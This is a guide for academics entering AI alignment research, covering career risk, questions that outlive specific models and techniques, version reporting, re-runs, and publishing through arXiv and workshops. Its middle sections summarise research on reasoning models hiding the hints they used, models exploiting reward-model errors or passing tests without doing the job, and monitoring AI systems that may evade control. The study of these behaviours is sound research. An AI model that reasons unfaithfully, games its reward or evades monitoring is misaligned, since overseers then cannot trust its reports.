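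That calculation treats the four projects as independent. If they all depend on one technique, a serious flaw in it could damage all four. A laboratory that wants to take risks should therefore vary its techniques as well as its questions.

### A student's risk and a professor's risk

A doctoral student who chooses the wrong project may lose the chance of a first academic post or run out of funding before finishing the thesis, while a tenured professor may lose citations, a grant renewal or some standing but normally keeps the job. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, the pressure to publish often leads young researchers towards incremental experiments. In that article, Evans proposes that funders support investigators independently of any one project, so that investigators can spread risk across several.

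Students can spread risk on a smaller scale. A thesis might begin with a modest project that is likely to produce a paper, such as a study of an open-weight model, and then move to a riskier project on a current technique. If a newer method replaced that technique partway through, the student would probably still have the first paper. If the student attempts the risky project first, the supervisor should set a date for deciding whether to continue.

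The number of papers expected of newcomers may also rise. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers in which Evans and colleagues identified authors who used AI in their writing. Those authors published more than three times as many papers as others and advanced faster in their careers. People who publish often may be more likely to use AI in the first place, but a student competing with them for jobs still faces a higher standard. The study also found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

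Professors face risks that students do not. They have more expertise to leave behind, and Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty among both older and younger researchers. A professor who moves the whole group to a new technique also makes that decision for the students, who share the risk without the protection of tenure.

Koppman and Leahey (2019), in *Who moves to the methodological edge*, found that scholars at top-tier universities were more likely to adopt unconventional methods in published work, as were men and scholars whose view of themselves already fitted the method. The difference between universities may reflect greater security or better resources at the top tier, among other things. A supervisor at a less prestigious university should not assume that a strategy that worked for someone at Stanford will work as well for their own student.

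### How language-processing researchers describe the pressure

Citation data can show what researchers published but not why they chose to work on it. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 natural language processing researchers, held between November 2022 and May 2023. In interviews of about an hour each, the researchers discussed how the field had changed during their careers.

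Participants described a cycle that begins every few years with an important new method. Many researchers first apply the method to other tasks, which is fairly easy and likely to succeed. When the obvious applications run out, more researchers study the method's flaws, its efficiency or how it works. Gururaja and colleagues call these the exploit and explore phases.

Some participants had done exploit work early in their careers in case their longer, riskier projects failed. Most considered such work low-status, though, and some said that being scooped was becoming more likely as the field grew. A mid-career researcher had given up chasing higher scores and said, "I'll let the grad students do that." This is understandable from someone with an established career, but it leaves the most crowded projects to the people who would suffer most from being scooped.

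The explore phase seems to suit many academics from other disciplines better. A statistician might find a flaw in how researchers evaluate a technique, or a philosopher might show that two groups mean different things by "deception". Such work starts after the technique has become popular, so arriving late matters less. It still needs readers who care about the problem after the technique has been replaced.

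One participant thought that papers challenging the dominant approach would get bad reviews, which could lead to their rejection. More participants worried about inexperienced reviewers than about inherent bias in peer review. Others feared that researchers were concentrating on too few methods. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model released in 2018, although some of those papers would only have mentioned it.

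Each participant had published at least three papers in language processing or a related area, so the interviews missed people who had just arrived or had given up early. Most participants worked at North American institutions, and the last interviews took place two months after GPT-4's release. The 26 interviews are good evidence of the pressures that established researchers noticed at the time, but cannot show how common those pressures were or how they affect alignment researchers in 2026.

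Other researchers responded to the same period with advice. *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023) lists 45 directions in 14 areas of language processing that large language models had left open. It suggests that researchers start from their own motivation and interests, and consider whether they like fast-paced research. Considering pace is useful for newcomers, because someone who dislikes monthly changes of method will probably not enjoy working on the latest post-training algorithm. But the advice is based on experience, and the paper does not test whether following it improves careers. A funder would also need to know whether the applicant can produce a result in time.

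### How turnover might help newcomers

Rapid change also helps newcomers. In a slow-moving field, they may compete with people who have used the same method for 20 years. GRPO was only 11 months old when it became famous, so few people outside DeepSeek could have had much experience with it. When a new method replaces an old one, some of the established researchers' skills become less valuable, and newcomers have fewer old methods to learn.

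Some of the interviews by Gururaja and colleagues support the claim that starting research has become easier. Participants reported that new students needed a few weeks to begin research instead of six months, and that some matched the best existing results within an hour of starting on a problem. They also described teaching students with no computing background to build language applications by writing prompts. However, they attributed these changes to shared software and ready-made models, which could have made starting easier even if techniques had changed slowly.

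The number of people publishing in the field's main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Many newcomers therefore entered the field, but growth in jobs and money could explain this just as well as turnover could. The figure also leaves out everyone who tried to enter and failed.

Established researchers keep several advantages when a technique changes. They may hear about the replacement before it is published, have the computing power to test it and understand the older ideas behind it. A specialist in sparse autoencoders who switches to linear probes has as little experience with the new tool as a historian who takes it up, but the specialist stays in the same field and can cite much of the same literature. By Hill and colleagues' measure, the specialist's switch would usually be a small pivot, while a historian starting on either technique would make a large one.

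The mismatch can even reduce the value of the expertise a newcomer brings. One interview participant described colleagues from linguistics departments who left language processing because its focus on machine learning alienated them. The field had less use for their knowledge of language, even though that knowledge was still correct. The same could happen to an academic who brings expertise in law or psychology to alignment if the field moves towards questions that only model developers can study.

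Turnover in methods probably helps newcomers most when they can learn a tool quickly and already have a question, a dataset or a method of measurement that established researchers lack. It helps much less when success depends on computing power or reputation. A prospective student can test this by asking a supervisor what the student could contribute if everyone had learned the new technique yesterday.

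### How to measure newcomers' choices

The datasets and interviews described above show that changing fields, being scooped and working under competition have downsides elsewhere in science. None of them follows people who entered alignment from another discipline, so they cannot show how often these newcomers chase new techniques, or whether those who do fare worse.

Researchers could answer this by recruiting applicants to alignment fellowships, doctoral programmes and grants before the applicants knew the outcome. They would record each applicant's discipline, career stage and planned research question, technique and model. They would then follow everyone for about five years, including those who were rejected or left the field, and record the time to a first result, any change of technique, whether others later used the result, and whether the person was still doing alignment research.

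People who choose risky projects may be more confident or better funded than their cautious colleagues, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Instead, a programme with suitable mentors could take applicants willing to do either of two kinds of project, such as improving a new technique or testing an older one's known weaknesses, and assign them to one at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% in the share of people with a usable result after two years, the experiment would need almost 100 people in each group at the usual 5% significance level. Several programmes would probably have to take part.

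Researchers could use the same records to test whether turnover helps newcomers. They would choose a set of techniques in advance, date each one's first serious replacement, and compare papers by newcomers and established researchers before and after that date. If turnover helps, newcomers' share of the work that other groups use should rise more after a replacement than it does over the same period in areas where the technique has not changed.

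## Choosing a question and a study design that survive a change of method

During a long project, others may replace the model or technique that researchers are using. Researchers can prepare by choosing a question that applies equally well to the next model and technique, and by planning the study so that changing either takes days or weeks and doesn't require a new grant.

### A test for method-agnostic questions

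A question is method-agnostic if its answer outlasts the model and technique used to study it. Researchers can test for this by writing the question out in full and replacing the model's name with "a model released two years from now", then replacing the technique with "whatever most groups use by then". The question passes if, after each replacement, someone would still want the answer and a researcher could still check it.

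"Does BatchTopK reconstruct Gemma 2's activations better than TopK?" compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder, so a group that had moved to natural language autoencoders would have no use for the answer. A question that survives this change is "How much of what drives a model's behaviour can an inspector recover from its activations?", because researchers can try any new tool on a model with a hidden motive that its trainers know about, as Anthropic has done.

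Requiring a checkable answer excludes questions that survive only because they are vague. "Are language models trustworthy?" will matter whatever models and techniques exist in ten years, but no experiment could settle it. Reviewers often object to broad questions for this reason, and they are often right. An applicant can meet the objection by describing, before the study starts, a result on a future model that would make the answer "no". If nobody in the group can think of such a result, the question is not ready for a grant application.

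### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produces the answer. A supervisor could read faithful reasoning to catch a model that is planning something harmful.

Lanham, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models rely on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. A model that gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake was probably not relying on its reasoning. Models relied on it heavily in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

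Seven months later, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) re-examined one of the measures, which compares a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If the answers match, the measure counts the reasoning as an afterthought and therefore unfaithful. By this measure, faithfulness had risen with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fallen. But a weak model that nearly always picks option A will give matching answers whatever its reasoning does. Correcting for such preferences turned the weak models' high unfaithfulness scores into low ones. A strong model's answers may also match because the model already has the information that the reasoning would supply, which does not make the reasoning unfaithful. These problems meant that the measure needed repair, but they did not affect the question it was meant to answer.

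By 2025 developers were training reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before every answer, so it was unclear whether results from 2023 still applied. Researchers asked the question again, often by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment on three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, that found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. The experiment used one benchmark and one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

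Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. For example, they checked whether a model justified the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) concludes that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

In 2026 the question became more detailed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning that open-weight models produce before answering with the answers they give. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that this reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. It also cites work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability". A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves important factors out of its reasoning.

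Researchers kept asking the same question for three years, but the answer changed. "More capable models reason less faithfully" was a fair summary of the 2023 results but would have been misleading about the reasoning models of 2025. Critics who say that findings may not carry over to new models are right in this case, and a well-chosen question does not remove the problem. It does keep the old finding useful, because later groups can compare their results with it. A student who took up the question in 2023 could have written a thesis with one chapter on each generation of models, and the change between chapters would itself have been a result.

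### What happens when training pursues an imperfect measure

A language model trained too hard for a high score from a reward model starts to exploit the reward model's errors. Its score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the small ones and tracked what the large one thought of the results. They needed a scale for how far optimisation had gone, and used

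d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the optimised model, π₀ the original, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different their answers have become. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the exploited errors cancel the improvement. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best stopping point, where the derivative is zero, is d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, best-of-n would reach its largest gain, 2.5, at a distance of 5 and lose all of it by a distance of 10.

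DPO, introduced the following year, has no separate reward model to exploit, so it could have removed the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods consistently led to over-optimisation. Even without a separate reward model, a model can still fit its training data too closely, and those data are only a limited sample of what people prefer. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models, so the result may not hold for models the size of GPT-4o.

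The later group could repeat the measurement because distance from the original model can be measured whatever the training algorithm. If Gao and colleagues had plotted quality against a quantity internal to PPO, such as its critic's error, nobody could have drawn the same graph for DPO, which has no critic. Newcomers should therefore prefer to measure quantities that the next technique will also have. The same question now applies to training with automatically checked answers, where the tests are the imperfect measure and a program may pass them without doing its job.

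### Questions tied to one variant

The earlier finding that GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because it divides by the standard deviation, was correct and useful. Anyone running GRPO could act on it the same day, but it is irrelevant to a training recipe without that division. The finding appeared about 13 months after GRPO was introduced and two months after the method became famous. An academic who had to win a grant first would have missed the period when it mattered most.

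| Question | With a new model | With a new technique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-4 deceive? | The answer describes a model few people use | Another test could still be run while GPT-4 is available | Tied to one model |
| Does GRPO's division by the standard deviation distort training? | Still matters to users of GRPO | Nothing to check if the new recipe has no such division | Tied to one technique |
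| How does pursuing an imperfect measure damage the true goal? | Can be measured again | Already measured again under DPO | Method-agnostic |
| Does written reasoning reflect what drives the answer? | Already measured again on reasoning models | Can be checked as long as models reason in writing | Method-agnostic, with a condition |
| Are language models trustworthy? | Still matters | No result would settle it | Too vague |

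The condition in the fourth row could fail. If developers switched to models that did all their intermediate reasoning in activations, there would be no written reasoning to test. Few questions would survive every possible change in method, so an applicant should state which changes would end the project.

Some researchers prefer to start from a concrete task on a current model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view after finding that it had learned less from its work on reconstruction scores than it would have from a measurable task. This is a good argument against projects without a test of success, and researchers on a method-agnostic project can address it by making such a task their first experiment. Researchers still disagree about which questions deserve the effort. A developer deciding whether to release a model next month needs to know how that model behaves,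 and a general answer in three years will not help. Academics who cannot deliver within months would do better to leave such urgent questions to people who can, or to collaborate with a laboratory on them.

### The Alignment Project's problem lists

Newcomers can choose a question from a published list of open problems. The UK AI Security Institute published several such lists, arranged largely by discipline, when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. They cover computational complexity theory, information theory and cryptography, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory and cognitive science. Other lists cover reinforcement learning, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training, and monitoring AI systems that may be trying to evade control.

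Theoretical questions hold up well when models change. Complexity theorists can study how a limited judge could check the work of a more capable system, for instance by having two AI systems argue against each other. Economists can study what incentives would lead a better-informed party to report honestly. Neither problem depends on a particular model, and a proof remains correct when a new model comes out, though its relevance can change. A theorem about debaters that always find the best argument has little bearing on trained models that don't, so a theoretical project should include a plan for checking whether real systems come close to its assumptions.

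Questions in cognitive science about systematic errors in human judgement also survive a change of method. People will supervise AI systems for some time, and their memory and attention will not change with the next release. But the material they judge will change. An experiment on whether people notice errors in GPT-4o's answers would need new answers from a more persuasive model, even if the instructions, participants and analysis stayed the same.

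The lists closest to machine learning need checking item by item. A problem about whether monitoring a model's activations catches deception that isn't visible in its written answers would pass, but one about making a particular kind of monitor more efficient would not. A group with quick access to models might still do well with the second problem. The areas on all the lists are broader than a single project, so an applicant has to choose a measurement and say what result would count against the expected answer.

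### Treating the model as a replaceable part

Once the question is settled, the study should depend as little as possible on any one model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) suggests that clinical trials either commit to the newest model available when the protocol is registered, and adapt from there, or treat the model as a replaceable component. In practice, a model is replaceable if the prompts, scoring and analysis run from one script, where the model's name is a setting that anyone in the group can change.

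Their evidence for the proposal is weaker than it looks. Randomised trials tested older models than other studies did, but the difference disappeared among studies of model families that were still receiving new releases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the lag comes mainly from which model researchers choose, and less from how long trials take. However, a trial that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new and then took two years would count as a study of a discontinued family because it was slow. Comparing only the families still in development would therefore hide some of the effect of slow research. That comparison also included only 22 randomised trials. The proposal is still sensible, because a replaceable model helps whether the lag comes from model choice or from slow trials.

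The protocol should give a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. A rule for a three-year project might read: "On the first day of data collection, we will take the model with the highest ECI score among those available to us through a public interface, the same developer's previous main model, and the highest-scoring open-weight model that fits on our hardware." Anyone can check later whether the researchers followed the rule. It also prevents them from trying several models and reporting the one that gives the most striking result. If an ethics committee or funder wants to see a named model, the application can give the one the rule would select today as an example.

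### Testing several generations

A study of one model cannot show whether its result depends on that model. Testing two models from the same developer shows whether the result changed between releases, and testing a third gives a first indication of whether the change continues. Betley and colleagues' paper would have been less useful without GPT-4.1, in which misalignment was more than twice as common as in GPT-4o. Testing models from a second developer helps separate the effect of greater capability from the effect of one company's training.

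Three or four models are too few to support a forecast, but testing that many is enough to keep researchers from making a claim about "AI" in an abstract when the result fails on a similar model. If a result appears in each generation and grows stronger, researchers have some reason to expect it in the next. If it appears in only one, the title or abstract should mention that.

At least one of the models should be open-weight, and the group should keep its own copy of the parameters and the software used to run it. This copy keeps the experiment repeatable and also serves as a control. Suppose a group repeats its study after a year and finds more deception in a new commercial model. Because the stored model is unchanged, a rise in its score as well would show that something in the group's own procedure has changed. If its score is the same as before, the new commercial model probably does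 behave differently.

### Version drift

Model snapshots offered under the same name can behave very differently. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites the best-known example, from Chen, Zaharia and Zou. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Half of the numbers were prime, so 51% is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues traced part of the fall to the June snapshot being less responsive to instructions to reason step by step. The test may have measured a change in how GPT-4 followed prompts more than a loss of mathematical ability, but a study that used the same prompt in both months would have reached opposite conclusions in March and June.

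Zhang criticised a review of language models in mental health care for combining four estimates under the name "GPT-4". He argued that the combined figure described no system a clinician could use. In *Authors’ Reply* (2026), Johnson, Leung and Chan agreed that drift may have contributed to the large differences between studies. They noted that their appendix recorded versions and test dates where the original papers gave them, but they could not say how much of the variation came from versions and how much from prompts, patients or tasks. If a paper omits the snapshot, a later reviewer can only narrow down which one was used from the publication date, since a paper from September 2023 cannot have used a snapshot from that November.

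The software between the researcher and the model can also affect results. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that one of its effects depends on the version of the client, the program that sends requests to the model. It therefore ties each such figure to a client version, a model snapshot and a date. The researchers also had trouble giving every model the same settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not accept the reasoning options they used for larger Claude models, so they compared each model at the most reasoning it allowed. A protocol that defines a setting by its purpose, such as "the maximum reasoning available", is more likely to survive this kind of change than one that specifies a number.

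### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI for reporting these details. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four blocks.

| Block | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Model identification | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
| Tier and comparison | Whether it is the family's larger or cheaper model, and why they chose it; whether they present it as a frontier model, a widely used one or an example of its tier; what they compared it with |
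| Configuration | Reasoning on or off; amount of reasoning; tools and search; any agent software around the model; prompting strategy |
| Evaluation and interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of what they call the Core 3: the exact model version, how the authors present the model, and whether reasoning was on. A paper that tested GPT-5.4 mini and presented it as the frontier would fail the second. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. However, the separate specification for the same checklist lists the exact version and the dates of testing as the grounds for rejection, and they have not yet reconciled the two lists. An author can satisfy both by reporting all four items.

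They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a cheaper model and no tools, and arrive at about 10%. Only three of the steps rest on direct measurements, and those also involved a change of model, so the final figure is an illustration. It is still a good reason to distrust a score reported without its settings.

Nobody has yet tested whether the checklist improves papers, and experience with existing rules gives some reason to doubt that it will. Guidelines for medical trials of AI already call for naming the version of the algorithm, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model specified it well enough to identify. Their search covered titles and abstracts, so some of the others may have given the version in the full text. A research group can use the checklist without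 waiting for journals to agree, and completing it takes a few minutes if the group's script saves the model identifier, the date and every setting with each answer.

### Judges that go out of date

Experiments often use a second language model to grade the answers of the model under study, because reading 15,000 answers by hand takes too long for most groups. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such a judge grades answers from newer models.

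Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, each in three ways. They collected answers to mathematics problems from a weaker, generally older group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger, generally newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test showed the judge a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, in both orders. The judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer both times, so it could not succeed by always choosing the first answer.

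Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. A second set of questions, covering subjects from law to psychology, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The stronger group included some much larger models, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of age and size. The questions also had definite right answers, so the results might differ for a judge of deception or flattery.

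A group that repeats a study with a newer model risks misgrading that model if it keeps the old judge, but changing the judge makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. In the same experiment, judges trained on the stronger models' answers graded the weaker models' answers about as well as the original judges did, and sometimes better. This suggests that a group that has stored its original answers can use the new judge to grade both sets. It should also check the judge's grades on a sample from each set against human ratings, because the judge could be wrong about both in the same way.

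### Re-running the study before submission and at revision

The first re-run should come just before submission. Researchers apply the selection rule again and, if the result is a different model, test that one too. The second re-run should come at revision, when they have to reopen the paper anyway and a higher-ranked model has usually appeared. In several of the journal articles that Iacono examined, researchers had added fairly recent models at this stage.

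Repeating only part of a study is sometimes enough. Iacono proposes a "sentinel" subset, a small group of cases chosen before the study begins because they are the most likely to change the conclusion. They might include borderline cases, difficult items and the most dangerous failures. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the change that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 20% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a group needs about 40 separate prompts per model. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290. Asking the same prompt many times is not a substitute for using separate prompts, because the answers will resemble one another. Nobody has yet established how well such subsets predict the result of a full re-run, so a surprising result should be followed by a full re-run.

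The computing cost is easy to estimate. Providers charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens the model produces:

cost = N × (tokens in × price in + tokens out × price out)

Suppose a study has three conditions and collects ten answers to each of 500 prompts in every condition, or 15,000 answers in all. Each answer uses 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

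| Item | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 answers | $75 | $750 | $825 |
| A judge reading 3,000 tokens and writing 200 for each answer | $225 | $75 | $300 |
| Full re-run | $300 | $825 | $1,125 |
| Sentinel subset of 50 prompts | $30 | $82.50 | $112.50 |

Prices differ between models and change often, so a budget should use the provider's current price list. The length of the answers affects the total more than most price changes do. Providers bill a model's reasoning as output, and if each answer took 20,000 tokens, the full re-run would cost $7,875 even if the judge read only the final answers. Requests that can wait up to a day are often half price. For most academic projects, paying someone to check the results will cost more than the computing, and a grant application should request funding for both.

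The group should decide in advance what it will do if the result changes. Iacono recommends leaving the planned analysis unchanged and adding the new result with its date, whether it strengthens or reverses the conclusion. If there is no money or time for a re-run, he suggests adding a short note at acceptance that lists the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. He also advises authors to name the event that would call for reassessing the conclusions, such as the developer's next major release. Minor releases can also change performance substantially. OpenAI's own figures show gains of about 6 to 15 points on four benchmarks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

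Some studies, such as a proof or a historical account of how people used GPT-4o in 2025, do not need to be re-run on a newer model. For all other studies, the group should publish its prompts, script and stored answers with the paper, because the next model may arrive after the grant has ended and the student has left, and someone else will then have to run the test.

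## Releasing results early through preprints, workshops and rolling review

A group that plans to re-run its study on newer models can release its first results in the meantime. It can post a preprint within days, present a short paper at a workshop about two months later, and submit the full paper to a journal that accepts submissions nearly all year. The research takes as long as before, but people can read the first results before formal publication.

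### Posting a first paper on arXiv

Most machine learning preprints appear on arXiv, a free online repository. According to its *latest news* page, it left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 and became an independent nonprofit. A newcomer posts a paper there in five steps:

1. Register an account, preferably with a university email address, and choose a subject category. Alignment papers usually belong under computer science, for instance in its machine learning or artificial intelligence category.
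2. Find an endorser, an established arXiv author who vouches that the newcomer's work suits the subject.
3. Upload the paper and choose a licence for it. Since 11 February 2026, as Physics Today (2026) reported in advance, arXiv has required a paper in English or a full English translation.
4. Wait for the moderators, who check that the paper is a scholarly work on a suitable topic. They may reject it or move it to another category, but they do not review its results.
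5. Post corrected versions when necessary. Each version has its own date, and the earlier ones stay public.

Posting a first paper on arXiv became harder in 2026. Until 21 January, an email address at a university or research institute was enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, a rule arXiv introduced to reduce fraudulent submissions. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt, but a physicist with 30 papers in the physics section may still need an endorser for a first paper in computer science.

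To qualify as an endorser, a researcher must have posted a certain number of papers in the subject area between three months and five years ago. A link on each paper's abstract page shows which of its authors qualify. arXiv sends the newcomer a six-character code to give to an endorser, who enters it in a form. Endorsers confirm that the paper fits the subject and that its author knows the basics of the field, but they don't have to check the results.

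A supervisor or a colleague in the computer science department is the best person to ask for an endorsement, since arXiv expects endorsers to know the author or to have seen the paper, and discourages mass emails to strangers. An academic whose co-author already posts in computer science can have the co-author submit the paper instead. Either arrangement is best made before the paper is finished.

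### Papers that arXiv refuses

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them following peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Review articles survey existing work, and position papers argue for a view. arXiv's volunteer moderators had previously let some in at their discretion. Language models had made these papers easy to mass-produce, and according to The Decoder, arXiv wanted to reduce the moderators' workload. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are unaffected.

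arXiv's rule that a position paper must first be accepted by a journal or conference matters most to newcomers from philosophy, law or history, whose first contribution to alignment may well be an argument. An essay on what "deception" should mean for a language model, for example, is probably a position paper. NeurIPS has a track for these, with the same 2026 deadline and decision date as its main conference. An author who used that track had to wait 141 days before posting the essay on arXiv, and longer if NeurIPS rejected it. Acceptance by a workshop may not satisfy the rule.

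The same author can still publish the essay immediately on a personal website, in a repository for the author's discipline or on LessWrong. The author could also add evidence. A philosopher who coded 200 papers and showed that two groups use "deception" differently would have a research paper, though the moderators would still decide how to classify it.

arXiv has also become stricter about machine-written text. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. Moderators look for unmistakable signs, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the suspension, some authors have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

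arXiv normally holds all the authors of a paper responsible, so an invented reference in a student's draft could cost the supervisor a year of posting. Somebody in the group should open every reference before the paper goes up.

### What a preprint secures

A preprint publicly dates a result, which helps its authors if another group later reports the same one. It also brings readers and citations months earlier, since alignment researchers readily cite unreviewed work. In computer science, a complete paper on arXiv can even confer status, according to a commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, though few promotion committees in other disciplines would agree.

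Journals outside machine learning have different rules on preprints. *Nature* and PNAS published the articles by Betley and Hagendorff although both had been public for months, and economists have long circulated working papers before submitting them. But an editor may treat a posted paper as already published, and arXiv keeps the earlier versions public even if the author withdraws the paper. An author should therefore check three things in the policy of every journal under consideration before posting:

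- whether the journal considers papers that are already online
- whether authors may update the preprint during review, and again with the accepted text
- whether authors must avoid publicising the preprint while anonymous reviewers have it

### DeepSeek-R1 from preprint to *Nature*

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, shows how much can happen between a preprint and its journal version. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists the company's release dates, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the date the paper was published in *Nature*.

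| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1, and posts the preprint the same month | 0 |
| 24 March | DeepSeek updates V3, its general model | 63 |
| 28 May | R1-0528 replaces R1 in DeepSeek's programming interface | 128 |
| 21 August | V3.1 replaces both R1-0528 and the updated V3 | 213 |
| 17 September | *Nature* publishes the R1 paper | 240 |
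| 22 September | V3.1-Terminus replaces V3.1 | 245 |
| 29 September | V3.2-Exp replaces V3.1-Terminus | 252 |

DeepSeek had therefore replaced R1 twice in its service before *Nature* published the paper, and it replaced the successor twice more within the next 12 days. DeepSeek reported that R1-0528 scored 87.5% on a mathematics competition, up from 70.0% for the original R1. The company kept the name "deepseek-reasoner" throughout, so a reader who tried it on publication day would have been testing V3.1. Anyone could still use the original R1 by downloading its parameters.

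Researchers had used the R1 preprint long before the journal version came out. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. Two groups had published corrections to GRPO by March, six months before the journal version.

Peer review still improved the paper. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and gave more detail about its training data and safety. It also disclosed in the supplementary material that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The company's researchers denied to the referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati,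 who reviewed the paper, said that the company had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the algorithms.

Few newcomers' preprints will get this much attention. R1 was a free, highly capable model with a large audience from the start, and its preprint might have had little influence otherwise. Groups with less famous results have to look for readers, and workshops are a good place to find them.

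### Non-archival workshops

Workshops at the large conferences usually take short papers and reply within a few weeks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Its organisers welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted by ICML or under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*). They could do this because the workshop was non-archival.

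The dates fitted the NeurIPS calendar well, and a group could have sent the same work to both.

| Date in 2026 | NeurIPS main conference | Interpretability workshop at ICML |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Deadline for full papers | |
| 8 May | | Deadline for papers |
| 12 June | | Decisions |
| 10 or 11 July | | Workshop |
| 22 July | Authors receive reviews | |
| 27 July to 3 August | Authors and reviewers discuss the paper | |
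| 24 September | Decisions | |

Authors who took both routes could hear objections in Seoul more than a week before they saw the NeurIPS reviews, in time to prepare answers for the discussion. They also reached an audience two months before NeurIPS decided, and lost nothing by presenting the paper if NeurIPS then rejected it.

Workshop page limits suit unfinished projects. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS (2025) accepted papers of four or nine pages. A four-page paper can present one experiment and one clear result, which a doctoral student might have by the end of the first year. Reviewing varies between workshops. Some give every paper three reviews, while others only check that a submission is relevant and competent, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality.

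NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its December meetings and suggested that they take papers until 29 August. It required them to notify authors by 29 September, five days after the decisions on main conference papers. A team that waited for the main decision before submitting to a workshop would probably have missed the deadline by almost four weeks, so it made more sense to send a short version in August, while the full paper was still under review.

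Some workshops have both archival and non-archival tracks, so authors need to choose the right one. BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop for language processing researchers, accepts archival papers and two-page non-archival abstracts. According to its *Call for Papers*, the abstracts can describe work in progress or work that has appeared elsewhere, and are not included in the proceedings. An author who chooses the archival track by mistake may be unable to submit the same paper to a journal later.

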